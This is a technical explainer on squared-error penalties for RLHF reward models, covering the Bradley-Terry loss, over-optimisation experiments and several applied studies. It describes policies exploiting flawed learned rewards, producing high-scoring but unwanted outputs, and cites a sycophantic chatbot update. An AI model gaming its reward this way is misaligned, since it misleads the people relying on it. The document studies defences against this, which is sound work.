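# Squared-error penalties on learned reward models as a defence against over-optimisation

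## How a learned reward is exploited, and what a squared penalty adds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare two outputs and say which they prefer. A neural network called the reward model learns from many such choices to give any output a numerical score, and further training then pushes the AI system, called the policy, towards outputs with high scores. Chatbot developers rely on RLHF, and researchers have also used it for agents that play video games. The score only approximates what people want, so under enough training pressure the policy starts producing outputs that score well but that nobody would choose. One proposed defence is a squared-error penalty, a term added to the reward model's training loss that grows with the squared distance between some function of the model's scores and a target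 value.

### From preference pairs to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual training sequence for language models. A pretrained model first learns to imitate answers that people wrote. Imitation is limited because good demonstrations are expensive and qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to copy. Judging is easier than writing, so annotators next compare two responses to the same prompt. In one example from the PRISM dataset, two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma"; the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second. The two responses and the preference label make up one preference pair.

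The reward model is usually itself a language model, with its final output layer replaced by a small component that produces one number, r. Nobody tells the network what the number should be for any given response. It has only the labels to go on, and it needs a rule that links labels to numbers. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard one from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring A to B depends on the difference between their rewards:

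P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Call the preferred response A and the rejected one B, and write m for the margin r(A) − r(B). Training then adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

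−log σ(m) = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, and it leaves two things open that the squared penalties try to settle.

The loss depends only on the margin between the two responses' rewards, so it does not fix the level of the scores. Adding 1,000 to every reward changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Liu and colleagues note that pairwise data identify only reward differences, so interpreting the scores requires either imposing a normalisation or looking only at comparisons.

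The loss also doesn't always have a minimum. Suppose A beats B every time. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at 2, 0.007 at 5, and 0.00005 at 10. It keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin is best. If annotators disagree and A wins three times out of four, the best margin is log 3, about 1.1, and a larger margin raises the loss. But when each pair has only one label, every pair looks like a certain win, and a network that ranks all its training pairs correctly can always lower its loss by multiplying all its rewards by the same factor greater than 1. In practice, training stops before the rewards grow very large. Lambert notes that most developers train for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

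Several papers trace problems to this runaway margin. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) attributes both bad reward models and bad policies to it when some comparisons are rare. In its example, a three-armed bandit (a toy problem with three options), the fitted preferences end up far from the true ones and the policy settles on a wrong option worth nothing. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing items whose rewards are fairly close, because the reward difference implied by a preference probability diverges as that probability approaches 1. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead adds a regulariser to the loss, which restores a finite optimum and slows the growth of the margin at high preference probabilities. The paper presents this as a guarantee against "over-optimization", but the guarantee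 concerns how the reward model fits preferences, while most of the literature uses the term for what a policy later does with the rewards.

### Over-optimisation and the gold-reward test

Over-optimisation occurs when further training on the learned reward keeps raising that reward while true quality stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy does earn more reward on new prompts as well as old ones, but the reward is a flawed measure of quality. His examples include long, confident answers that help no more than short ones, and rare tokens repeated because the reward model happens to score them highly.

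The best-known public case Lambert gives is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, after which the model told a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful". OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Lambert adds in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics. A production failure like this has many possible causes, so it can't show how much of the damage came from the reward model. Isolating the reward model's contribution requires a second measure of quality that the policy never trains on. Lambert describes one such check by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a set of preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model, and at around 150,000 training samples its gains stopped carrying over to the other. The two reward models probably shared many errors because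 they were trained on the same kind of data, so the gap between reward and actual quality may well have opened earlier.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran a cleaner version of the test. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels to serve as proxies. They trained the policy only against a proxy and used the gold model to check the results. Because scores have no natural zero, they shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0.

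They optimised against the proxy in two ways. Best-of-n draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters. In both cases they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

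The proxy score kept climbing and the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d(a − b·log d)

Here a and b are fitted coefficients, which the paper writes as α and β. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. The authors chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, before running n = 60,000, so its match with the later data was a real prediction. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at the origin, where the authors say it likely fails.

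Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward, and so most of b, to the policy moving into regions where the proxy had no training data. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and apply that rule to lengths where it no longer holds. If the proxy differed from the gold reward only by well-behaved independent noise, there would be no fall, because pushing the proxy up would still raise the gold reward, only more slowly. Larger reward models had a steadily smaller b. More data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. The study used GPT-3 models and artificial labels, and it leaves out another source of error, the gap between what annotators mark as better and what people actually want.

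### Restraining the policy, and what the data allow

The usual defence acts on the policy. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where the reference is normally the model the policy started as and β sets the price of moving away from it. This charge is the KL penalty, and Lambert calls it the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026. The policy that solves the problem exactly gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β). Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt cancels out of that expression, while multiplying them by a factor does not, so the scale of the rewards and the value of β are tied together.

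The KL penalty is popular, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it allowed a higher proxy score at a given distance from the starting policy with no measurable gain in gold reward. Its effect was like that of stopping training early. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. Lambert is more favourable to the penalty, saying that a stronger one reduces over-optimisation at a given distance but requires more training steps. Gao and colleagues' curves don't support that claim, but they come from one set-up.

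Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how far to optimise the policy with a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They argue that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K).

Their derivation treats the gold rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A policy that moves by K can gain at most s√(2K), even if the gold rewards are known exactly. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and provide no information about the rest. The best of N normal draws lies roughly s√(2 log N) above the average, so this second limit is about s√(2 log M), after allowing for how many of those responses are relevant to a given prompt. The achievable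 gain is set by the lower of the two limits. A budget for K that grows more slowly than log M therefore wastes data, while one that grows faster risks over-optimisation.

To test the part about data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the peak gold reward on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. When the labels always followed the gold score, √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the peak. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones, it explained 95% to 96%. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm. For the smallest proxy, plain log M did about as well as √log M with clean labels (99.0%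 against 99.2%) and slightly better with noisy ones, though √log M fitted better for the larger proxies with clean labels. With either form, the peak rises slowly as data is added. A 500-fold increase, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √log M by only 40%. The tests covered best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates the KL penalty's ideal solution. They did not include a policy trained by reinforcement learning or human labels.

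The theoretical half of the paper is more informative about squared penalties. Its cap applies to any policy that draws on those M comparisons, however one fits the reward model to them. If the theoretical model is roughly right, changing the reward model's loss can't raise the cap, but it could still help a policy get closer to it or make the decline beyond the peak less steep.

### The squared penalty and the case for it

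The KL penalty leaves the reward model as it is, faults included. Lambert observes that most reward models have no regularisation beyond the preference loss. A squared-error penalty fills that gap by changing what the reward model learns:

loss = average of −log σ(m) + λ × average of (q − t)²

Here q is a quantity computed from the rewards, t is its target, and the penalty coefficient λ sets the weight of the second term. When λ is zero, the loss is the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Five choices of q and t are in use.

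| What the penalty acts on | q | t |
|---|---|---|
| The size of every reward | r(A) and r(B), each on its own | 0 |
| The sum of a pair | r(A) + r(B) | 0 |
| The mean of a training batch | average reward over the batch | 0 |
| The jump between successive time steps, for agents that receive a reward at each step | reward at one step minus reward at the step before | 0 |
| The distance from a non-zero target | each reward on its own | a chosen number other than 0 |

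A squared penalty can stop the margin from growing without limit, because raising the margin from zero to infinity lowers the preference loss by at most 0.69 per pair, while the square of a growing reward has no upper bound. If a pair always comes out the same way and the penalty is λ times the average of the two squared rewards, the margin that minimises the total loss is about 3.9 with λ = 0.01 and about 2.1 with λ = 0.1. Not every penalty in the table limits the margin. A penalty on the sum of the two rewards is zero whenever they are equal and opposite, however far apart they are.

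The penalty is easy to confuse with training a reward model on numerical ratings, say from 1 to 7, by minimising the squared difference between its score and the rating. Those ratings come from people, differ from response to response, and provide all the information about quality. For the penalty, the designer fixes the target in advance without looking at the preference data, so a reward model trained on the penalty alone would learn nothing about preferences. Ratings can also be used in the preference loss. According to Lambert, Meta's Llama 2 did this by subtracting a larger number from m when annotators saw a clearer difference between two responses. This pushes the rewards of such pairs further apart, whereas a penalty on the size of rewards pulls them together.

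The argument that a squared penalty protects against over-optimisation is a chain of three claims:

1. The penalty makes rewards less extreme.
2. Less extreme rewards have fewer false peaks, meaning responses that score far above their true quality.
3. With fewer false peaks, the policy has less to exploit.

Each claim can fail without the others. The penalty acts on responses in the training data, but if Gao and colleagues are right about the cause of the fall, the problem occurs on responses unlike those. Moderate scores on the training responses don't guarantee moderate scores on unfamiliar ones, although a network that learns smaller weights overall may well produce both.

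The link between extreme rewards and false peaks is less certain. Dividing every reward by ten makes them all less extreme but keeps their order, so best-of-n would still pick the same responses, including the bad ones. The penalty reduces the number of false peaks only if it shrinks wrongly high rewards more than others, and nothing in the formula identifies which rewards are wrongly high.

To test whether the penalty leaves the policy less to exploit, one can train reward models with and without it, optimise a policy against each, and compare the gold-reward curves. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs is easier to measure and may be a reasonable substitute. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs are equally robust to optimisation. But the models they compared differed in size and amount of training data, and none was trained with a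 squared penalty.

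## Penalising the size of every reward

The plainest squared penalty charges each reward for its distance from zero. For one preference pair the loss becomes

loss = −log σ(m) + λ × (r(A)² + r(B)²)

where m is the margin r(A) − r(B). Ridge regression works in a similar way, except that it keeps a model's coefficients small, while this penalty acts on the numbers that the network puts out. The formula uses the sum of the two squares. Some implementations take their average instead, which is half as large, so a λ of 0.1 on the average has the same effect as 0.05 on the sum.

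### How far the penalty shrinks a margin

Suppose many annotators compare A with B and a fraction p of them choose A. The average preference loss is

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

which depends only on the margin. The penalty depends on the two rewards separately, so it also settles their level. For any given margin, the sum of the squares is smallest when the rewards are equal and opposite, at m/2 and −m/2, and it then comes to m²/2. Substituting that leaves a function of m alone:

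−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m) + λm²/2

Its slope is σ(m) − p + λm, and setting the slope to zero gives the condition for the best margin:

p − σ(m) = λm

The left-hand side is the gap between the share of annotators who chose A and the share that the reward model predicts. Without a penalty, the gap closes at m = log(p/(1 − p)). With a penalty, some of the gap remains, and more at larger margins. The left-hand side falls as m grows and the right-hand side rises, so the equation has exactly one solution, even at p = 1, where the plain Bradley-Terry loss has no minimum.

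| λ on the sum of squares | Best margin at p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 1.99 | 3.14 | 3.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 1.24 | 1.59 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The penalty shrinks the margins of strong preferences proportionally more than those of weak ones. With λ = 0.1, a 60% preference loses 29% of its margin, a 90% preference loses 44% and a 99% preference loses 65%. This happens because the logistic function flattens as the margin grows. Near m = 0 it is almost a straight line with a slope of 1/4, so the penalty divides the margin by about 1 + 4λ, which is 1.4 here. At larger margins, raising the margin further, say from 3 to 4, hardly changes the predicted probability. It therefore reduces the preference loss only slightly, while the penalty keeps growing with the square of the margin.

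Differences among strong preferences therefore almost disappear. Without a penalty, the margin for a 99% preference is more than twice the margin for a 90% preference. With λ = 0.1, it is only 28% larger, and nearly equal to the margin for a unanimous preference. The reward model also becomes underconfident. For a choice that 90% of annotators made, it predicts a probability of only 78% (a margin of 1.24), and for a unanimous choice it predicts 84%.

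In the last row of the table, where λ = 1, the margins for 60%, 90% and 100% are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 5, the same as the ratio of p − ½ in the three cases. A plain Bradley-Terry reward measures the logarithm of the odds that one response beats another, while a heavily penalised reward measures something closer to the share of votes above one half. Both scales put a single pair in the same order, but they differ in how much better they rate a strongly preferred response.

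Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so p is 1 for each pair on its own, and the formula gives every pair the same margin. Intermediate values of p arise because a network gives similar pairs similar margins, and some of those pairs have opposite labels. The best margin depends on the proportion of labels on each side, not their number, so a 9,000 to 1,000 split among annotators produces the same shrinkage as a 9 to 1 split.

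The figures also depend on A and B appearing in no other comparison. Suppose instead that A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and nobody compares A with C. Without a penalty, both margins are 2.20. With λ = 0.1, B's reward is zero by symmetry, so A's reward has to supply the whole margin over B, and C's the whole margin below it. The penalty for a given margin is larger than when two rewards split it equally, so each margin drops to 0.92, compared with 1.24 when only A and B are compared. The same 90% preference can therefore produce different margins depending on which other comparisons are in the data.

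### Use in language-model training

A few projects depart from the usual practice of training the reward model on the preference loss alone. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues trained a chatbot called Beaver with two separate learned scores. A reward model scored helpfulness and a cost model scored harm. They built each from LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and added a squared penalty to both losses. For the reward model the loss is

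average of −log σ(m) over pairs + μ × average of r² over responses

Their μ multiplies an average over responses, so it equals 2λ on the scale of the table above. They set it to 0 in the first of three training rounds and to 0.01 (λ = 0.005) in the other two.

This penalty is light. At its optimum, a unanimous pair has a margin of about 3.9, which implies a 98% probability that the preferred response wins. The margin for a 90% preference falls from 2.20 to 2.09, and the margin for a 60% preference barely changes. A coefficient this small mainly limits the pairs whose margins would otherwise keep growing. Even this effect may have been small, because Dai and colleagues trained each reward model for only two passes over the data. They also used weight decay, which keeps the network's parameters small and so indirectly limits its outputs.

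Dai and colleagues say they added the terms for better generalisation and more stable training. Their published settings include no two runs that differ only in the penalty, so the switch from 0 to 0.01 can't show whether it helped. Each round used fresh data generated by the latest chatbot, and rounds two and three added prompts that the researchers had written to attack it. The researchers also changed the policy's learning-rate schedule, the cost threshold and the weight on imitating reference answers. Any of these changes could explain an improvement from round one to round two.

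The same penalty can also be applied to the cost model, where zero has a meaning. Annotators also labelled each answer as safe or harmful, and the cost model's loss includes terms that push the two classes to opposite sides of zero. Shrinking the costs keeps an answer on its own side but moves it closer to the boundary. For the helpfulness reward, zero is only a convenient midpoint. Policy training in *Safe RLHF* compares the average cost with a fixed threshold, which Dai and colleagues moved from 0 to −3 in the round in which they introduced the penalty. A threshold of −3 is harder to reach when the scale is compressed.

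Open Assistant, a project to build and release an open chatbot, may be another example. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) outlines the usual RLHF sequence but gives no penalty term or coefficient, so it does not confirm that the project used a squared penalty, or test one.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) provides more direct evidence on whether rewards keep growing during training, though for a related method. It deals with graded judgements, in which annotators also indicate how strong their preference is, and the model learns the thresholds between grades along with the rewards. Rewards and thresholds can grow together without limit and keep reducing the loss, as the margin can in the ordinary Bradley-Terry case. In the training runs, rewards kept growing at λ = 0 and stayed bounded at λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, on both training and evaluation data. They were slightly smaller at λ = 1 than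 at λ = 0.1.

The penalty in those runs acted on the thresholds, and the rewards stayed bounded only because the loss ties the two together. The result therefore supports the first step in the argument for squared penalties, that they make rewards less extreme, but it doesn't test a penalty on the rewards themselves. The λ values for the two penalties are also not directly comparable, since λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 gave similar results in those runs, while the same change in the table above cuts a unanimous margin from 1.63 to 0.40.

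### Rewards implied by a Q-function

Robots and simulated agents usually receive a reward at every step. An annotator compares two short clips of behaviour, and the Bradley-Terry model uses the difference between the clips' total rewards. If the clips have the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward does not change that difference. The constant can still affect the next stage of training, and *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) used a squared penalty to solve this problem.

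Their method does without a separate reward network. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms learn a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward that follows from taking a given action in a given state. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step. If Q is known, so is the reward that it implies:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the next state)

Here s is the state and a is the action. Hejna and Sadigh put this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and train Q directly on people's choices. They then update their estimate of each state's value with an ordinary reinforcement-learning step, and repeat the two steps.

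Without a penalty, the repetition may never converge. Over infinitely many steps, adding a constant c to every reward raises Q by c/(1 − γ), which is 100c when γ is 0.99. The reinforcement-learning step pushes Q upwards until it reaches a maximum. If the implied rewards can drift upwards without increasing the preference loss, that maximum keeps rising. Hejna and Sadigh therefore add λ times the average squared reward to the loss, to keep the rewards bounded and make the minimum unique.

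Hejna and Sadigh prove this for the tabular case, where the reward for each combination of state and action is a separate parameter. The loss is then that of logistic regression with a squared penalty on the coefficients. The preference loss can be flat in some directions, but the penalty adds a positive multiple of the identity matrix to its matrix of second derivatives. The total loss therefore curves upwards in every direction and has one minimum, and the alternating procedure converges to the best policy for the reward at that minimum. The proof requires the penalty to cover every combination of state and action, including those that no annotator saw. In practice, they apply it to the labelled clips and to a larger set of unlabelled behaviour, weighting the two equally.

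Using unlabelled data partly answers the objection that a squared penalty acts only on the training pairs. Here the penalty also keeps rewards near zero at states without labels, though it still doesn't cover behaviour absent from both datasets.

Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on eight datasets of real human preferences, collected earlier by Kim and colleagues. Four involve simulated walking and hopping, and four involve a robot arm that lifts a cube or moves a can. Each dataset has only 100 or 500 comparisons. They set λ to 0.5 for the walking and hopping tasks and 4 for the robot arm, then removed the penalty and left the other settings unchanged. They trained each version with five random seeds. The scores below are normalised, and higher is better.

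| Task and source of behaviour | λ = 0 | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replayed training data | 10.4 | 73.6 |
| Hopper, medium and expert data | 52.8 | 74.5 |
| Walker, replayed training data | 4.9 | 59.9 |
| Walker, medium and expert data | 58.8 | 108.5 |
| Lift, proficient operator | 85.2 | 97.6 |
| Lift, mixed operators | 52.6 | 87.2 |
| Can, proficient operator | 25.4 | 74.8 |
| Can, mixed operators | 13.8 | 57.6 |

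The penalty helped on all eight, and the average score rose from 38 to 79. Few regularisers have such a clear ablation, but this one measures whether this particular algorithm can learn at all. Hejna and Sadigh attribute the poor scores at λ = 0 to implied rewards that keep increasing and drive up the Q estimates, which is a failure of convergence rather than over-optimisation.

A comparison from the same experiments supports this reading. Hejna and Sadigh also trained a conventional reward network on the same preferences, then ran reinforcement learning on its fixed outputs. They list no squared penalty among that network's settings and stopped training it after 20,000 steps. Its average score across the eight datasets was 84, slightly above the penalised method's 79. Once a reward network stops training, its rewards can't drift any further, so the main reason for the penalty in Inverse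 Preference Learning no longer applies. However, training the conventional network for too few or too many steps hurt the policy. The penalised method was less sensitive to its λ, and in many cases only large changes made much difference.

The λ values of 0.5 and 4 are much larger than the 0.01 in *Safe RLHF*, but they apply to individual steps, whose rewards can be very small. Hejna and Sadigh trained on sections of 64 steps for the locomotion tasks. If two such sections share a margin evenly across all their steps, each step's reward is only 1/128 of the margin, and its square is smaller still. For a unanimous pair taken on its own, λ = 0.5 on the average squared step reward would allow a margin of about 7.7. Placing a section's whole reward on one step makes the penalty 64 times as large as spreading it evenly over all 64 steps.

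In sequential tasks, the annotator's choice leaves open how a clip's total reward is divided among its steps, so a penalty on size influences that division. Hejna and Sadigh count this as an advantage because it discourages rewards that jump after a small change in state or action. Spreading the reward evenly seems a sensible default for a task such as walking, where quality accumulates gradually. It suits tasks less well where one action, such as dropping a can, decides the outcome.

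### Learning from a chip designer's layouts

Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, applied the penalty to chip design. The task is to place large components, such as memory blocks, on a chip one at a time. Earlier systems mostly rewarded short wiring, which captures only part of what makes a layout good. Chen and colleagues took finished layouts produced with an expert's help and reconstructed each one as a sequence of placements. At each step they paired the expert's position for a component with a random legal position and labelled the expert's position as preferred. They trained a reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and a penalty α|r|², where α corresponds to λ. They added the penalty to avoid rewards that were too large in scale or too complex in structure.

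These data are an extreme case of the problem the penalty addresses. The expert's position wins every comparison by construction, so only the penalty and the end of training limit the margins' growth.

To check the reward model, Chen and colleagues counted how often it scored the expert's position above all of a set of random alternatives. It did so 99% and 100% of the time on the two training designs, and 99% of the time on ariane136, an unseen design with components similar in size and number to those of a training design. On superblue18, which differs considerably from its training design, the rate was 9%, the same as random choice.

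This is reward-model overfitting, and the penalty didn't prevent it. It is hard to judge how much that counts against the penalty, because Chen and colleagues report neither the value of α nor a run without the penalty. Perhaps α was too small to matter, but probably no value would have been enough. The reward model for superblue18 had learned from 50 layouts of a single other design, and penalising large rewards adds no information about what a good position looks like on a different chip.

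Chen and colleagues also trained a reward model from the expert's moves without pairing them with alternatives, using a reward implied by a Q-function, much as Hejna and Sadigh did. This model was less accurate on the training designs, at about 78%, but reached 38% on superblue18. This second method's general objective also includes a reward regulariser, so the difference is better evidence about the two ways of learning from an expert than about the penalty.

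Chen and colleagues trained a placement policy on superblue18 using the reward model that had scored no better than chance there. It beat a policy with the same network architecture trained to shorten the wiring on all six measures of wire length, congestion and timing. On ariane133, the preference-trained reward model was the more accurate of the two learned rewards, 99% against 77%, but it led to a layout with 59 design-rule violations, against 18 for the other. Chen and colleagues attribute the worse result to overfitting to the expert data. On both designs, accuracy at picking out the expert's move was a poor guide to policy quality, so a squared penalty's effect on this accuracy may not predict its effect on the policy.

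### Training policies with and without the regulariser

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, ran the comparison that the chip study lacks. They trained reward models with and without a squared regulariser, froze them, and trained a policy on each. The task was to drive a simulated robot across open ground to a goal while avoiding obstacles. People compared clips of the robot's behaviour in 350 queries and also ticked reasons for their choices, such as safe clearance or a shorter path.

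The regulariser has two parts. For a clip of T steps with rewards r₀ to r₍T−1₎, it adds

average of rₜ² over the T steps + average of (rₜ₊₁ − rₜ)² over the T − 1 jumps

Nayak and colleagues sum this penalty over the two clips in a pair and average over all pairs. The rₜ² term penalises the size of each reward, and the other term penalises changes between neighbouring steps. Every regularised model used both terms, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

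Nayak and colleagues trained four reward models: one with the regulariser, one with the reason labels, one with both and one with neither. The policy then received the simulator's reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned reward. A run counted as a success if the robot reached the goal without a collision. Three annotators also compared matched pairs of runs without knowing which policy had produced them.

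| Multiple of the learned reward | Reason labels | Success without regulariser | Success with regulariser | Blind preference without | Blind preference with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No | 66.7% | 75.0% | 33.1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1 | Yes | 73.3% | 78.3% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| 0.2 | No | 65.0% | 81.7% | 23.1% | 81.8% |
| 0.2 | Yes | 68.3% | 73.3% | 66.6% | 80.0% |

The regulariser raised the success rate in all four comparisons. The largest gain, from 65.0% to 81.7%, came with the higher multiple and no reason labels, where the policy depended most on an otherwise unguided reward model. In a separate evaluation, a policy trained only on the simulator's reward succeeded 67.5% of the time. These figures suggest that the learned reward improved the robot's success only when it was regularised.

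The samples are small, however. Nayak and colleagues describe 30 runs per method, but every success rate in the table is a multiple of 1/60, which would fit two batches of 30. If so, the gains without reason labels are five and ten extra successes out of 60. A gain of five could easily be luck, and although ten is harder to attribute to luck, the runs came from very few trained policies, and retraining a policy can change its success rate by several points.

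The baseline is also a little unclear. Nayak and colleagues say they trained every policy on the combined reward, but elsewhere they call the preference-only model an "environment-only" baseline. This ambiguity doesn't affect the rows with reason labels, where the regulariser added five percentage points at each setting.

The blind comparisons check quality without relying on the simulator's reward. They favour the regulariser strongly without reason labels, but much less with reason labels at the 0.1 setting. Nayak and colleagues don't say which policy each one was compared against, and a policy's preference rate depends on that choice. The results for the robot's clearance from obstacles are also mixed. Without reason labels, the regulariser left clearance almost unchanged at the lower multiple, 1.80 against 1.82, and increased it from 1.78 to 2.05 at the higher one.

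Uniform shrinkage can't explain the gains, because Nayak and colleagues normalised the learned reward (rescaled it to a standard size) before policy training. If the regulariser had only divided every reward by ten, normalisation would have undone the change. Any benefit must come from changes in the relative sizes of the rewards, such as a smoother sequence within a clip or heavier shrinkage of extreme values.

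It is uncertain whether the regulariser was strong enough to cause such a change. Nayak and colleagues list a weight of 0.001 for it but omit the weight from the formulas for the four-way comparison. At a weight of 0.001, if one step in a 50-step clip has a reward of 1, the size term pulls that reward towards zero with a gradient of 0.00004. Early in training, the preference loss pulls on the first step of the same clip with a gradient of about 0.5. At that weight, the penalty would matter only if rewards became enormous, which is unlikely in a small network trained for 20 passes over 315 pairs. If the comparison used a weight of 1 instead, the pull would be a thousand times stronger and an effect on the policy much more plausible. Repeating the comparison at several stated weights, with the size term alone in some runs, would show whether the gains come from penalising large rewards.

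## Penalising the sum of the two rewards in a pair

A penalty on the size of every reward both fixes the level of the scores and limits the margin. An identity separates the two effects:

r(A)² + r(B)² = ½(r(A) + r(B))² + ½(r(A) − r(B))²

The squared sum depends on how far the pair's midpoint lies from zero, and the squared difference is the squared margin. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, penalise only the sum. The loss for one pair becomes

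loss = −log σ(m) + λ × (r(A) + r(B))²

They write η for the coefficient and set it to 0.01. They added the term to fix the free constant in the Bradley-Terry model, which they needed to do before they could combine several reward models into one. They don't claim that it helps stop a policy from exploiting a reward model.

### Why a group of reward models needs a common level

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models using a simple rule, such as taking their average, median or minimum. If one model wrongly gives a bad answer a high score, the other models' scores may offset the error. But the preference loss doesn't fix the constant that each model adds to all its scores for a prompt, and Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this makes the median and the minimum meaningless.

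Suppose an ensemble uses the median score of three reward models to compare a good answer with a bad one. Two models give the good answer 1 and the bad answer −1, while the third gives the reverse. The median is 1 for the good answer and −1 for the bad one, which agrees with the majority. Adding 10 to both of the first model's scores and subtracting 10 from both of the second's changes no model's preference loss. But the good answer's scores are now 11, −9 and −1, with a median of −1, and the bad answer's are 9, −11 and 1, with a median of 1. The ensemble's scores now match those of the one model that is wrong, only because the constant added to that model's scores, 0, lies between the other two.

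The pair-sum penalty prevents this on the training pairs by pulling the midpoint of each pair to zero in every model. On new prompts, it works only if the network has learned to do the same. It also doesn't adjust the models' scales, so a model with margins twice as large as the others' still has twice the influence on an average.

The average doesn't need the penalty, at least for ranking answers to the same prompt, because each model's constant shifts all the answers' rewards equally and leaves the order of the averages unchanged. In the experiments, the average usually did as well as the other rules or better, so the ensembles that least needed centring were among the best. Reward models that learn from labels on single items, such as whether a summary is factual, have no free constant, and Eisenstein and colleagues combined those without the penalty.

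### The TRL setting

TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models, includes this penalty and calls λ the `center_rewards_coefficient`. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* documentation recommends a value of 0.01, though TRL leaves the penalty off by default. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which matches TRL's features to the papers behind them, gives the purpose as "resolving the issue of underdetermination", meaning the free constant. EasyDeL, another training library, has a setting with the same name and lists a default of 0.1, ten times the value Hugging Face recommends.

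The documentation also describes an older way to centre rewards, which is to compute the reward model's average score after training and subtract it. This removes one constant shared by all prompts, but not a constant that differs from prompt to prompt. The pair-sum penalty can remove both, because it acts on each pair separately. It is therefore stricter than the documentation's phrase "mean-zero outputs" suggests. Rewards of 5 and 5 for one pair and −5 and −5 for another average zero, yet each pair adds 100λ to the loss. (A penalty on the mean of a whole batch would charge nothing for them.)

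A centred score carries little information about absolute quality. If one prompt has two excellent answers and another has two terrible ones, the penalty pulls the midpoint of each pair's rewards to zero. The better of the two terrible answers can then score higher than the worse of the two excellent ones.

Anyone copying the formula should check its sign. *Helping or Herding?* adds the squared sum to an objective that training maximises, which would push the sum away from zero. This must be a misprint, because the text says the term pulls the sum towards zero. *Squared Sum of Rewards Regularization*, a page on the educational site 1Cademy, makes the equivalent mistake by subtracting the squared sum from a loss to be minimised. Hugging Face's version correctly penalises the squared sum.

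A third-party guide to TRL on Mintlify, a documentation platform, also describes the purpose differently. It says that centring "helps with reward hacking", another name for exploiting the reward model. Neither the paper nor Hugging Face's documentation makes that claim.

### An isolated pair can still have any margin

For a pair that shares no response with any other, the preference loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards and the penalty only on their sum. The reward model can therefore bring the sum to zero without reducing the difference, whatever the value of λ. The table compares the pair-sum penalty with the penalty on size from the previous section, both at λ = 0.01.

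| r(A) | r(B) | Margin | Preference loss | Penalty on size | Penalty on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 11 | 9 | 2 | 0.13 | 2.02 | 4.00 |
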